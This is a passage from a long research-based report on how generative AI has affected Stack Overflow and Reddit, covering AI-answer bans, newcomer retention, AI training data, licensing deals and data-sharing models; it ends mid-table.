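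Other sites in the network can set different policies on AI text. A company draft, *Proposed changes to Help Center articles to include mention of AI-generated content*, refers users to their own site's policy. Where a site allows AI text, the draft treats using it without attribution as plagiarism.

The company has meanwhile built AI answers into its own products. Answer Assistant, an experiment meant to reduce the number of unanswered questions, ran on the sites for arts and crafts, Raspberry Pi computers and user experience. It wrote answers that stayed hidden until users with at least 50 reputation points had checked and edited them. Most early responses on Meta Stack Exchange were negative.

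In December 2025, Stack Overflow launched AI Assist, a chatbot on the main site that draws first on the community's answers (Stack Overflow, 2025). If it finds nothing suitable, an AI agent answers the question directly, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

A site can ban AI-written answers and still offer a chatbot, because people who use AI Assist know that a machine is replying, while readers of the archive expect a person's work. But AI Assist weakens the help page's argument that people can get AI answers elsewhere. It also answers questions that the archive doesn't cover, which is the situation Sun's proposal to publish private solutions was meant for.

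### What the ban changed

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with r/AskProgramming, a Reddit forum, before and after the ban. Relative to the forum, Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more positive in tone and more complex in language, and received more upvotes. The wording of questions didn't change noticeably. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

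The researchers suggest that people tried harder to show their knowledge once AI was banned. They compared each user's posts with that user's own earlier posts, so the departure of people who wrote short answers can't fully explain the gain. But the gain may be small. In one robustness check in the online appendix to *Unraveling the Impact*, answers grew by only about 0.4, apparently in words, and gained about 0.8 votes each.

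The timing is a bigger problem because the ban began five days after ChatGPT's release. The comparison therefore attributes to the ban any harm that ChatGPT did to Stack Overflow but not to r/AskProgramming. Burtch and colleagues found this difference between Stack Overflow and Reddit's programming communities, so ChatGPT is more likely than the ban to explain most of the drop in posts, and probably in first-time contributors. Harder questions may also have needed longer answers.

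The researchers checked their result against Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT, which came months after the release. They also asked 440 people on the survey site Prolific how they would answer questions on a forum if it prohibited AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 meant no change, the average was 0.62 for effort, 0.38 for friendliness and only 0.11 for depth of knowledge. The respondents were guessing about their own behaviour after reading about both policies, so their answers are weak evidence of what Stack Overflow's answerers did.

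Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied bans across the Stack Exchange network. ChatGPT became available to every site at once, but only some sites banned its answers, which helps separate the effect of the bans from the effect of ChatGPT's release. After a ban, people asked more questions, but a smaller share of questions got a satisfactory answer within the expected time. Both effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

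These results suggest that, for a programming site, a ban made little difference to how many questions people asked or how quickly they got good answers. Elsewhere, a ban increased questions on topics where AI was unreliable and people wanted contact with other people, but it hurt answers in communities where AI was reliable and contact mattered little.

### Machine-written text on Reddit

Most of Reddit has no single rule on AI, so it is a useful place to see how much machine-written text appears. In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector over comments posted in 51 popular communities from January 2022 to December 2024. Because detectors do badly on short texts, they used only comments of at least 250 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 190 words in total), which left about 9 million of 38 million comments.

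| Community | Highest monthly share of long comments flagged as machine-written | Month |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.46% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.69% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.33% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.13% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.28% | September 2023 |

These are peaks, and typical months were lower. r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, is the most similar of the five to Stack Overflow. The r/teenagers figure is suspect because the detector also flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT existed, many of them repetitive and unpunctuated.

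La Cava and colleagues flagged a comment only when the detector's confidence was at least 99%. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimated share, so the true figures could be well above those in the table. On average, no more than about 2% of a community's active users posted any flagged comments in a given month, and even those users wrote most of their comments themselves.

Readers didn't seem to mind comments flagged as machine-written. Of 102 comparisons of votes, each within one community and month, 76 showed no reliable difference between flagged comments and the rest, and 25 of the other 26 favoured the flagged ones. Votes may therefore do little to filter out machine-written text, at least where readers can't test an answer by running it.

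Newer figures for Reddit are scarce. Ibrahim and Zaki's detector test runs to November 2025, but it compares groups of communities and doesn't give an overall share of AI-written text. The developer Pieter Levels has complained that promotional bots have taken over Reddit, according to Huxiu. Neither study supports a claim that strong, though both left out short posts, which a bot could easily write.

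*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large estimate, found AI-written or AI-edited text on about 24% of all web pages in August 2026. That share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. Because these figures include human writing revised by AI and cover pages of all kinds, they don't measure the share of Reddit comments written by AI. They do make it unlikely that Reddit's share has stayed at its 2023 level.

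### Whether AI help makes up for lost answers

AI can also help people answer more questions. *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* (Shan and Qiu, 2025) tested this on Stack Overflow using difference-in-differences. Users who wrote answers with AI posted almost 17% more answers a day than those who didn't, and their answers were easier to read and about 23% shorter. Together, these figures imply that they wrote about 10% less text in total, which may be an improvement if the missing text was padding.

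People who had used AI for longer seemed to learn from it and answered more questions. Those who used it intensively gained less, which Shan and Qiu attribute to the mental effort of reading and checking so much output. The reduced contribution for which Ibrahim and Zaki cite the study applies only to heavy use. Shan and Qiu recommend moderate, responsible use over a total ban.

The 17% probably overstates AI's effect on a typical answerer. People chose whether to use AI, and someone newly enthusiastic about the site might have started using a chatbot and answered more questions anyway. The ban also gave AI users a reason to hide their use, which makes it hard to tell them from non-users.

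Even at face value, a 17% increase is far too small to replace what the site lost. If one answerer in ten used AI this way, total answers would rise by 1.7%. The site's totals already include answers written with AI, and they still fell steeply. Even among the users in Kim and colleagues' study who mostly asked questions, whose answers became slightly more like a chatbot's, new answerers did not come close to replacing those who stopped.

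AI probably helps most when people know the subject but write slowly or struggle to explain themselves. They can check the chatbot's text, so the asker gets something better than an unchecked reply. Newcomers who paste in text they don't understand benefit least, because they risk a suspension, learn little, and give the asker an answer that a chatbot could have supplied directly. AI also doesn't replace established contributors, who can often tell when a plausible answer is wrong. *Unraveling the Impact* reports that users with higher reputation cut back their answers more than others after the ban.

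Faster answering is also of limited use to a site that is short of questions, because using a chatbot to write answers does not bring in more questions.

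## Whether losing newcomers means fewer answerers later

Answerers leave every question-and-answer community, even in good years, so a community needs a steady supply of new ones. Many people who worry about losing beginners think new answerers come from that group. The beginner with the two pandas tables asks a simple question, returns with harder ones, and a year or two later helps someone else merge two tables. If a chatbot merges her tables instead, the site loses both her question and her later answers. This argument is right only if a fair share of askers become answerers and the site has few other sources of answerers.

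### Learning at the edge of a group

The argument draws on *Situated Learning* (1991), in which the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a craft mainly by taking part in it. They called the early stage legitimate peripheral participation. A newcomer does small jobs at the edge of the group, where mistakes do little harm, and the group accepts the newcomer as someone who belongs. One of their examples was tailors' apprentices in Liberia, who began by hemming and sewing on buttons and learned to cut the cloth last, because a bad cut ruins the garment.

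The theory fits question-and-answer sites only loosely. An apprentice who sews on buttons is doing a small part of a tailor's work, but a beginner who asks a question makes work for other people and gets little practice in answering. Fixing a typo in a stranger's post or commenting that a method no longer works is closer to what the apprentice does.

AI can also disturb this path for people who do take part. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), based on interviews with 16 Wikipedia editors who had used language models to edit, reports that the models interrupted how newcomers learn and turned peripheral tasks into ones that need editorial judgement. For example, a newcomer who would once have corrected a comma can now generate a paragraph, and has to decide whether it belongs in the article. Experienced editors used the same tools to explore new topics and gained confidence. All 16 had edited Wikipedia,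 so the interviews can't show how many people AI kept from starting.

### How many askers go on to answer

*From Asking to Answering* has the best count of how many people ask questions before they start answering them. It used a July 2019 copy of Stack Overflow's data and covers the 1,188,419 people with at least five posts, who had written 84% of all questions and answers on the site. About 375,000 of them (31.5%) had never posted an answer. For about 40% of users, the first post was an answer. That 40% could refer to everyone in the data or only to those who ever answered, so between 28% and 41% of these active users asked first and answered later.

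People who stay for a while commonly go from asking questions to answering them. Newcomers as a whole do so much less often, since roughly half of all users post only once and so can't do both.

The paper calls this a "leaky pipeline", and the leak was growing each year well before ChatGPT. Only about half of the active users who had joined since 2014 posted an answer within two years. The paper also cites Furtado and colleagues, who found that people who asked many questions in one period were more likely to leave the site than to start answering.

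Posting a first answer seems to be the hard step. People who post one answer usually post more, but they post the first one later than they would if they asked and answered in random order. To post it, they have to find a question they can solve and reply before somebody else does.

About 4,000 of the mostly-askers in Kim and colleagues' data had answered nothing in the year before ChatGPT's release, and 611 of them, about 15%, began answering in the following year.

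*From Asking to Answering* also used regressions to identify what predicts a first answer, though these show associations, not causes. People who had filled in their profile had 3.7 times the odds of ever answering, but many may have filled it in after they became answerers. The odds were 18% higher for each additional year since registration, partly because older accounts had had more time to answer.

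Users whose names suggested they were women had 52% lower odds of answering than similar men. The paper's phrase "52% less likely" overstates the gap. If 70% of similar men answered, 52% lower odds would mean 53% of the women did, making them about a quarter less likely to answer.

A hostile atmosphere had little effect on whether people ever answered. If downvotes made up 18% of the votes in someone's main subject instead of 8%, roughly the gap between C and ASP.NET, their odds of ever answering were only 3.6% lower. That difference was no longer statistically significant in the smaller sample for which the researchers could infer gender and location. Hostility may do most of its damage before the fifth post, and the study leaves out anyone who stopped before then.

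### What an upvote did

Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, ran a randomised experiment on Stack Overflow to test whether a good experience causes people to contribute. Between 20 June and 19 October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, a script picked new questions at random and gave each zero, one or two anonymous upvotes. The researchers then followed 22,856 askers, with one question per asker.

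Within four weeks, 28.8% of the people who got upvotes had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, a relative increase of 6.3%. The share who had answered somebody else's question was 18.4%, compared with 16.3%, a relative increase of 12.9%. These figures combine people who got one upvote with people who got two. One upvote raised asking by about 9% and answering by about 15%. The researchers detected no further effect from a second upvote, but their sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

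After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had almost vanished. The effect on answering had halved to 6.4% but was still statistically significant, and the researchers read this as a lasting change. But they measured whether people had posted any answer since the upvote, so the gap shrinks when people in the comparison group post their first answers later. It fell from 2.1 percentage points at four weeks to 1.4 at twelve. Some of the upvotes therefore brought forward answers that people would have written anyway.

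Another weakness of the experiment is that about a third of the chosen questions dropped out of the sample, mostly because they were deleted, and upvoted questions were more likely to remain. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing people, Wachs and colleagues found that the combined effects on asking and on answering could each be slightly below zero. The effects of a single upvote stayed positive, so those results are more reliable.

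An upvote also moves a question up the site's rankings, where more people see it and may answer it. Among questions with no answer yet, upvotes raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points and the chance that the asker later answered somebody else by 2.3 points. If upvotes led askers to help others only by attracting answers, getting an answer would have to raise an asker's chance of helping by 29 points (2.3 ÷ 7.9). Among people who got no experimental upvote, those who received an answer were 18.7 points more likely to help others later, about 65% of that figure. Even 18.7 points is probably an overestimate of an answer's effect, because people who attract answers differ from people who don't. Getting an answer therefore explains at most about two-thirds of the upvotes' effect on answering. The same calculation gives at most a fifth for their effect on asking.

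Upvotes had no clearly stronger effect on first-time posters, who made up 29.5% of the sample, than on other posters. They raised the share of first-time posters who answered somebody within four weeks by 1.3 percentage points, from around 7.5%, and the share of other posters by 2.5 points, from 19.5%. The gain for first-time posters was therefore smaller in percentage points but slightly larger in proportion. Neither difference is clearly more than chance.

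### Receiving help and then giving it

In *Help Converts Newcomers, Not Veterans*, Strahringer, Prüß and Riemer (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about newcomers. From more than 21 million Stack Overflow questions, they estimated that receiving an answer significantly raised the rate at which people went on to help others, but mostly among newcomers. The effect faded as people gained experience on the site. They think gratitude motivates people to start helping, and reputation and status motivate them later.

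Strahringer and colleagues studied answers, while Wachs and colleagues gave upvotes, and an upvote led to an extra answer less than a tenth of the time. The studies also used different comparison groups. Wachs and colleagues compared first-time posters with everyone else, but the median person in their sample had only 15 reputation points, so many of the others were nearly as new. An effect that fades gradually over years would be hard to see in that comparison.

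The upvote study provides stronger evidence of a cause because it used random assignment. Strahringer and colleagues compared matched users over time, which removes steady differences between people but not other things that might change at the same time. For example, someone who has just learned a lot about pandas may write a clearer question, get an answer quickly and also become able to help others.

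An older study, Yan and Jian's *Beyond reciprocity* (2017), found that newcomers to Stack Overflow who received high-quality answers became more likely to ask again but less likely to answer others. Yan and Jian attribute this to the bystander effect, in which people hold back because others seem to be handling the matter. Votes on a newcomer's question increased both asking and answering, which agrees with the later experiment. Richard Millington of the community consultancy FeverBee writes in *Social Responses To Questions* that the result matches what his firm has seen. Yan and Jian warned that their study was not a controlled experiment.

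How quickly newcomers get an answer also matters. Strahringer and colleagues found the strongest effect when an answer arrived within roughly 30 to 60 minutes, while the asker was still likely to come back. The median wait on Ethereum Stack Exchange in 2025 was nearly 13 hours. A site that answers slowly therefore probably turns fewer of its remaining newcomers into answerers, even if it eventually helps them all.

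### How a core shrinks while its members stay

Suppose a community's core loses a fixed share $x$ of its members each year and gains new members from the newcomers who stay. If $n$ newcomers arrive each year and a share $k$ of them stay, the core changes by

$$C_{t+1} = (1-x)\,C_t + nk$$

and it stops changing when the people who leave equal the people who join, at a size of

$$C^* = \frac{nk}{x}$$

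Du and colleagues measured one-year retention on the two code-heavy Stack Exchange sites before and after generative AI, and their rates can fill in most of this formula. The newcomer counts, 1,000 a year before and 500 after, are invented.

| What changes | Newcomers a year | Newcomers kept | Core leaving each year | Steady core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before AI) | 1,000 | 11.5% | 42.3% | 272 |
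| Only regulars' departures | 1,000 | 11.5% | 45.9% | 251 |
| Only newcomer retention | 1,000 | 6.0% | 42.3% | 142 |
| Only arrivals | 500 | 11.5% | 42.3% | 136 |
| All three | 500 | 6.0% | 45.9% | 65 |

The core ends up 76% smaller even though regulars are almost as loyal as before, so a study that followed only regulars would miss most of the decline.

Turnover is so high in this example that the shortage would appear quickly, with the core falling from 272 to 177 after one year and to 98 after three. In a more stable community, it would appear much later. If only 10% of the core left each year, the same loss of newcomers would shrink the core by 7% in the first year and by 30% after five years.

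These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast for any real site. The formula counts every newcomer who is still active after a year as a member of the core, while Du and colleagues' regulars had at least ten recorded interactions. If only half of those newcomers became regulars, both cores would be half the size, but the proportional fall would be the same. Some regulars only ask questions. The formula also assumes a constant departure rate, but a shrinking site might drive people away faster. 500 newcomers may be too many, since activity on those two sites fell by about 80% from its peak. With 200, the steady core would be 26.

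A smaller core also has fewer questions to answer. If questions fell by 80% and the core by 76%, each remaining member would have slightly less to do. The site would still suffer, because 65 people know fewer obscure subjects than 272 do, and a question would wait longer for one of them to visit.

New arrivals can hide falling retention for years. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes this in a program where volunteers write notes adding context to posts on the social network X. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The program still gained more authors than it lost, partly because X was opening it to new regions, but by 2024 it covered every region and could no longer grow that way. The researchers therefore track how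 many new authors write a second note within four months, which gives an earlier warning than the total number of authors.

### Answerers who were never beginners on the site

One reason to worry less about losing newcomers is that many of Stack Overflow's answerers started by answering questions rather than asking them. A site could in principle recruit more people like them from universities, companies and the teams that maintain software libraries. The Wiki Education program does something similar for Wikipedia by having university students edit articles as coursework. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) cites a finding that these students were more likely than comparable newcomers to be editing a year later.

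But people who come to answer need questions, and Stack Overflow has lost nearly all of its new ones. Chatbots and paid work also compete for their time, as they do for that of the established contributors who have left. The arithmetic above applies whether newcomers begin by asking or by answering.

AI might also train beginners in private, so that they arrive with better questions and are ready to answer sooner. There is some evidence for better questions, since *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found that question quality rose more among inexperienced users. But it also found significant declines in both the number of new users and the share who stayed. Nobody has yet shown that people who learn to program with a chatbot later answer strangers' questions in large numbers.

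Losing beginners therefore probably reduces the number of later answerers, but by far less than one for each beginner lost, because most of them would never have answered anything. Those who would have are hard to replace, because the other people a site might recruit are also losing their reasons to take part.

### What helps newcomers stay

Reminding established members to be kind has worked on at least one site. In *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities*, Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues (2025) studied mydealz, a German site where people share shopping bargains. In October 2016, the site began showing a short message above the comment box on a newcomer's first post, saying the poster was new and suggesting a tip or a thank-you. Newcomers' posts then received 54% more comments than they otherwise would have, judging by how comments on other members' posts changed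 over the same 180 days. Newcomers whose first post carried the message were 10% more likely to post another deal within a year.

This was a natural experiment, not a randomized trial, because the site made the change for its own reasons. The 54% may be an overestimate if members simply moved their comments from established posters to new ones. The comments became only slightly more positive, and the newcomers' later posts were no better. The lack of improvement in posts matters more on Stack Overflow than on a bargain site, because Stack Overflow volunteers object to weak questions at least as much as they worry about losing people.

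A 10% gain is also small next to the losses. In the example, it would raise newcomer retention from 6.0% to 6.6% and the steady core from 65 to 72, while bringing arrivals back to 1,000 would raise the core to 131. Stack Overflow's clearer rejection notice had a much larger effect on the people who saw it.

Wikipedia has tried many more schemes, with uneven results. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* reviews several of them. Newcomers invited to the Teahouse, a friendly place to ask questions, were more likely to keep editing. MoodBar, which let newcomers say how their editing was going and get a reply, raised retention only slightly. In the study's own data, a reply from a mentor raised newcomers' editing by 1.8 percentage points over 14 days, but had no detectable effect on those who didn't know what to work on. Pethig and colleagues also cite a game that taught people how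 to edit. Players liked it, but it made no difference to how much they edited afterwards.

Ford, Lustig and colleagues (2018), in *We Don't Do That Here*, ran a month-long mentoring program on Stack Overflow that sent novices to a help room for feedback while they were still writing a question. *From Asking to Answering* suggests extending this kind of help to people's first answers. A regular could invite a less experienced user to answer a question and promise to edit the attempt, or the site could encourage newcomers to add a second solution to a question that already has one, where nobody is competing to answer first. The second idea would still work on a site with very few new questions, because the archive has millions of old ones.

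## What the decline does to the data that AI models learn from

AI companies have trained models on Stack Overflow's archive for years, so the fall in questions leaves them with less new text to train on. Whether this harms the models depends on what they learn from the archive and how easily companies can get the same material elsewhere.

### What the archive adds to plain text

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Documentation can teach it what a function is supposed to do, but the question-and-answer page about merging two pandas tables contains more. It opens with a real problem, described by someone who didn't know the cause, in roughly the words the next person with that problem will use. The scores on its two answers show which one readers preferred, and the dates show which is newer. A comment warns that one method stopped working in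 a later version.

The votes are valuable because chatbots learn, in a later stage of training, which of two replies people prefer. Companies usually pay people to compare replies, but Stack Exchange readers have already done this by voting. A question with five answers gives up to ten comparisons. In 2021, Anthropic researchers used comparisons from Stack Exchange and Reddit as early training for a model that scores replies. Votes are a rough measure of preference, since older answers have had longer to collect them.

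The best-documented training set that includes the archive is the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text that the research group EleutherAI published in 2020. Stack Exchange supplied about 5% of it, and EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile. Meta's first Llama model, in 2023, used the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, with the answers to each question sorted by score. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) also cites CodeInsight, a smaller set of Stack Overflow coding problems and solutions. Companies now disclose much less. For example, Meta didn't publish the training data for Llama 3.1, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the archive.

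### Fewer questions about new tools

Tangermann, in *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow*, quotes a programmer who put the worry simply: "What do LLMs train off of now?"

If a future version of pandas changes how tables merge, a model trained on Stack Overflow's archive might keep recommending code that no longer works. It would have seen the old method thousands of times and the new one hardly at all, because the archive now grows so slowly. In September 2026, Stack Overflow received 969 questions about all technologies combined. A year at that rate would add about 0.05% to an archive of 24 million questions. If the same change had come in 2015, hundreds of people would have run into the new error, and the archive would have had pages explaining it within weeks.

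Fono and colleagues describe a possible loop in which fewer contributions make the models worse, and worse models discourage people from contributing. The second step is doubtful, because people would have more reason to return to the site if chatbots got worse at programming. This is how the archive recovers in Sun's model. The loop works only if too few answerers are left by then to make returning worthwhile.

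People still ask questions, but now they type them into chatbots. Huxiu suggests that knowledge may move from public pages into official documentation, AI companies' private logs and small personal sites. For the company that holds them, the logs may be better training data than Stack Overflow. They record what people ask, what the model replied and often whether the reply worked, since a user whose code still fails tends to come back and complain. However, they lack competing answers from other people and corrections that strangers add years later.

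Anyone could download Stack Overflow's archive, but outside companies and university researchers can't read a chatbot's logs. A new competitor can't copy the record that a company gets from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. So the loss of public questions is a bigger problem for competition and research than for the largest AI companies.

### Where models can learn instead

AI models became much better at programming in 2025 and 2026, while Stack Overflow lost most of the new questions it was still getting. A steady supply of new questions therefore can't have been essential to the improvement. The archive may still have helped, because companies can keep training on its 24 million old questions after people stop adding to them.

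Much of the improvement came from code that a computer can check. A company gives a model a programming task with a set of tests, lets it write 100 attempts, runs them all, and trains it to write more like the ones that pass. No person has to write or judge the solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training when it released its R1 model in January 2025. The same approach works for a new library. A coding agent can also install the library, read its source code and try things out while helping a user, without any retraining.

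Tests show whether code works on the cases somebody thought of, but they may miss that it is insecure or that the library's developers plan to remove the function it relies on. Stack Overflow's comments often warned about these problems. Documentation can too, and it exists from the day a tool comes out, but its writers have to guess where users will get stuck.

AI companies can also have a model write its own exercises, or pay people to write them. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) mentions Outlier and DataAnnotation, which often pay people by the hour to produce training data. A large AI company could probably afford such work, though Fono and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive, as it may be for a university. If an expert earned $50 an hour and took half an hour per answer, answering all 109,120 questions from November 2022 would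 cost about $2.7 million, and a year of such months would cost about $33 million. Paid experts still need to know which questions to answer, and companies can find those questions in the private logs.

A direct test would compare how well the same models handle libraries from before and after the archive thinned, with and without the documentation to hand. Fono and colleagues' data give a partial answer. They measured how unfamiliar a question is to a model by its perplexity,

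$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word fragment before seeing it, and $n$ is up to 64 fragments from the start of the question. A model that gave every fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. With Pythia, a question titled "JPQL nested join", about a long-established query language, scored 3.6. A question about Ollama, a newer program for running AI models on one's own computer, scored 140. In the researchers' examples, the questions that were both unfamiliar to Pythia and popular with readers were all about new AI tools.

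This confirms that new tools are unfamiliar to an old model, but it shows little about the effect of an archive with fewer posts. Pythia was trained on text collected by 2020, so a tool from 2023 would be unfamiliar to it however many people had asked about that tool. Perplexity also measures how poorly the model predicts the wording of a question, which may contain an odd file name, not whether the model could answer it.

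The archive should matter most for questions that nobody can settle by running a test. For example, the evidence on whether a border crossing is slow on Sundays is what other travellers say. Reddit sells its data on this basis. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, says in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) that nothing else is comparable to Reddit's collection of human experiences. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. The supply of such data has also held up better, both on the cooking and travel sites and in Reddit's advice forums. So far, the questions people have stopped posting are mostly those for which models least need new human answers. But if a growing share of posts were written by machines, the remaining data would be less useful, because a model would partly be learning from other models.

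### Licensing deals

Both Stack Overflow and Reddit began selling access to AI companies in 2024.

| Date | Site | Buyer | What the companies announced or the press reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Reddit | Google | Access to posts for AI training, reportedly $60 million a year |
| February 2024 | Stack Overflow | Google | Answers for Google Cloud's AI assistant, sum not disclosed |
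| May 2024 | Stack Overflow | OpenAI | Access to the archive, with credit to the site in ChatGPT, sum not disclosed |
| May 2024 | Reddit | OpenAI | A deal similar to Google's |

Before going public in March 2024, Reddit told investors that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total and ran for two to three years, so the earliest are due to end around now. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described reports that Reddit wouldn't extend Google's right to train on its content, and Reddit's shares fell. They fell another 21% after its next results included no new deals, although revenue had grown 61%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). In October, Reddit said it would continue to license its content.

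Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes licensing, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of the total and up 35% on the year before (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*).

Stack Overflow doesn't publish a comparable figure. In October 2026 its blog was still advertising Stack Data Licensing, which offered "decades of verified, technical knowledge". That description fits an archive valued for its old answers. Those answers should lose value as software changes, unless buyers find that models can learn lasting general skills from old questions.

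Licensing payments go to the companies that run the sites, and the people who wrote the posts get no share. An equal split would give most users very little. Reddit has more than 27 billion posts and comments, so if all its non-advertising revenue came from licensing and went to users, each post or comment would earn about 0.7 cents a year, and someone with 1,000 comments would get about $7. Paying more for useful answers would be fairer, but someone would have to decide which answers are useful.

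### Protests and the public data dumps

Stack Overflow's contributors publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text, even commercially, as long as they credit the author and share adapted versions on the same terms. People dispute whether training a model counts as such reuse. Contributors can't withdraw the licence. After Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their own popular answers in protest. Moderators restored the answers, and some of the protesters were suspended.

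The licence also limits what Stack Overflow can sell, because anyone can take the same text from the free data dump. A paying customer mainly gets faster, more convenient access and a good relationship with the company, so the company has a reason to make the free copy less convenient.

Stack Exchange paused its data dumps in 2023, which angered many of the striking moderators, but soon resumed them. In July 2024 it stopped uploading them to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Users now have to log in, request the file for each site separately, and confirm that they won't use it to train a large language model. Volunteers have put copies back on the Internet Archive, as the licence allows. The conditions inconvenience honest researchers more than they do a company willing to ignore them, and much of the research on Stack Overflow's decline relies on the dumps or on the Data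 Explorer.

Reddit's users had an earlier fight over access in 2023, when the company began charging for heavy use of its API, the interface through which other software reads and writes posts. It did so partly because AI companies had been collecting its data for free. Several popular apps closed because they couldn't afford the fees, and thousands of forums went private in protest. Pang and colleagues, who surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11, say that the pricing and worries about data mining strengthened users' sense of injustice. They concluded that companies' attempts to steady their income may speed up the decline by breaking the community's sense of give and take. The sample is small and was partly recruited from the communities, so it is better evidence of committed users' feelings than of how many users leave.

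Reddit is now also restricting who can read its pages. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, accusing it of scraping (copying pages automatically) without permission. On 29 October 2026 it announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site, and will begin testing the change outside the United States this quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) describes a plan to require sign-ins for most content to deter scraping. Reddit told Fischer that most unauthorized scraping targets pages that people can read without an account.

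People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they land on, but may need an account to see more. The change could affect many people, since 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter weren't logged in, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026). Reddit's data may become more valuable to sell because they are harder to read for free, and the public archive would be smaller even if users kept writing as much.

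### When a site should share its data with an AI rival

Taitler and colleagues analyse the choice that such a site faces in a game between a content site and an AI company that compete for the same users. The site moves first and decides what fraction $\alpha$ of its data to share. The AI company then decides how much data $x$ to buy from experts, at a cost of $c$ per unit. Users stay with the site only if the AI lacks what they want, which gives the site a share of

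$$T = (1-\alpha)(1-x)$$

The site earns $T r^f + m\alpha$, where $r^f$ is what all the users are worth to the site and $m$ is the price of its data. The AI company earns $(1-T)r^g - cx - m\alpha$, where $r^g$ is what all the users are worth to the AI company. If $m$ is negative, the site pays the AI company to take its data.

A question-and-answer site can keep more users by sharing data with the AI company it competes with. In Taitler and colleagues' example, all the users together are worth 1 to either side, and expert data costs 0.32 per unit. If the site shares nothing, the AI company buys all its data from experts and takes every user. Once the site has shared 68% of its data, most new expert data would duplicate what the AI already has. Another unit would attract users worth only 0.32, the same as its cost, so the AI company stops buying and the site keeps the remaining 32% of users.

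| Arrangement | Site earns | AI company earns |
|---|---|---|
| Site shares nothing | 0 | 0.68 |
| Site shares 68% and pays 0.1 per unit | 0.252 | 0.748 |
| Site shares 68% for free | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Site shares 68% and receives 0.1 per unit | 0.388 | 0.612 |

The first two rows are from the paper's example, and the other two follow from the same formulas. The site always gains from sharing. The AI company earns more than it would with experts alone only if the site pays, and it earns the same if the data are free. In the example, the site would keep sharing 68% at any fee up to 0.28 per unit.

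Google reportedly pays Reddit, so the basic version of the game doesn't describe that deal, probably because it treats expert data as a perfect replacement for the site's data. Hired experts could write good answers about pandas, but they would struggle to recreate billions of comments about people's own experiences. In an extended version, where the two kinds of data overlap only partly, Taitler and colleagues find that both sides can gain from a deal in which the AI company pays. The basic version fits Stack Overflow better because tests and paid programmers can replace much of what the site offers. The site's position worsens as those replacements get cheaper. If $c$ fell from 0.32 to 0.26, the site would have to share 74% to stop the AI company from buying elsewhere.

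The game also assumes that the site controls who gets its data. Reddit's login plan is meant to achieve that control, while Stack Overflow's licence makes it difficult. The amount of data in the game is fixed, so the game can't show whether people would contribute less after learning that the site had sold its archive.

### Sending a forum the questions a model can't answer

Fono and colleagues propose that an AI company pass questions its model handles badly to a forum, where people would answer them. Unlike Sun's proposal to publish solutions found in private, this would publish unsolved problems. The company would get expert answers for its model to learn from, and the forum would get new questions. The researchers rule out payment because volunteers might resent others profiting from their unpaid work, and because a forum that depended on an AI company's money might start to serve the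 company's interests.

Each week the company submits up to 100 questions from its private pool, and the forum publishes up to 50 of them. Neither has to explain its choices to the other. The company learns from past decisions which questions the forum is likely to accept, then ranks each question by its value multiplied by its chance of acceptance. A question worth 60 with a 20% chance scores 12, so it ranks below one worth 30 with an 80% chance, which scores 24.

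The researchers simulated a year of this, from July 2024 to July 2025, with real questions from five Stack Exchange sites, mostly Stack Overflow. They measured a question's value to the company by its perplexity and its value to the forum by its page views. The forum used a classifier to predict which questions would be popular. The researchers retrained it every quarter because the topics that drew readers kept changing. Without retraining, it became worse than guessing within a year.

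They compared the results with an ideal in which both sides share all their information and choose together. The best joint choice is too hard to compute exactly, so they estimated it with several shortcuts and used the highest value each side reached.

| How the company chooses its 100 questions | Forum's share of its ideal value | Company's share of its ideal value |
|---|---|---|
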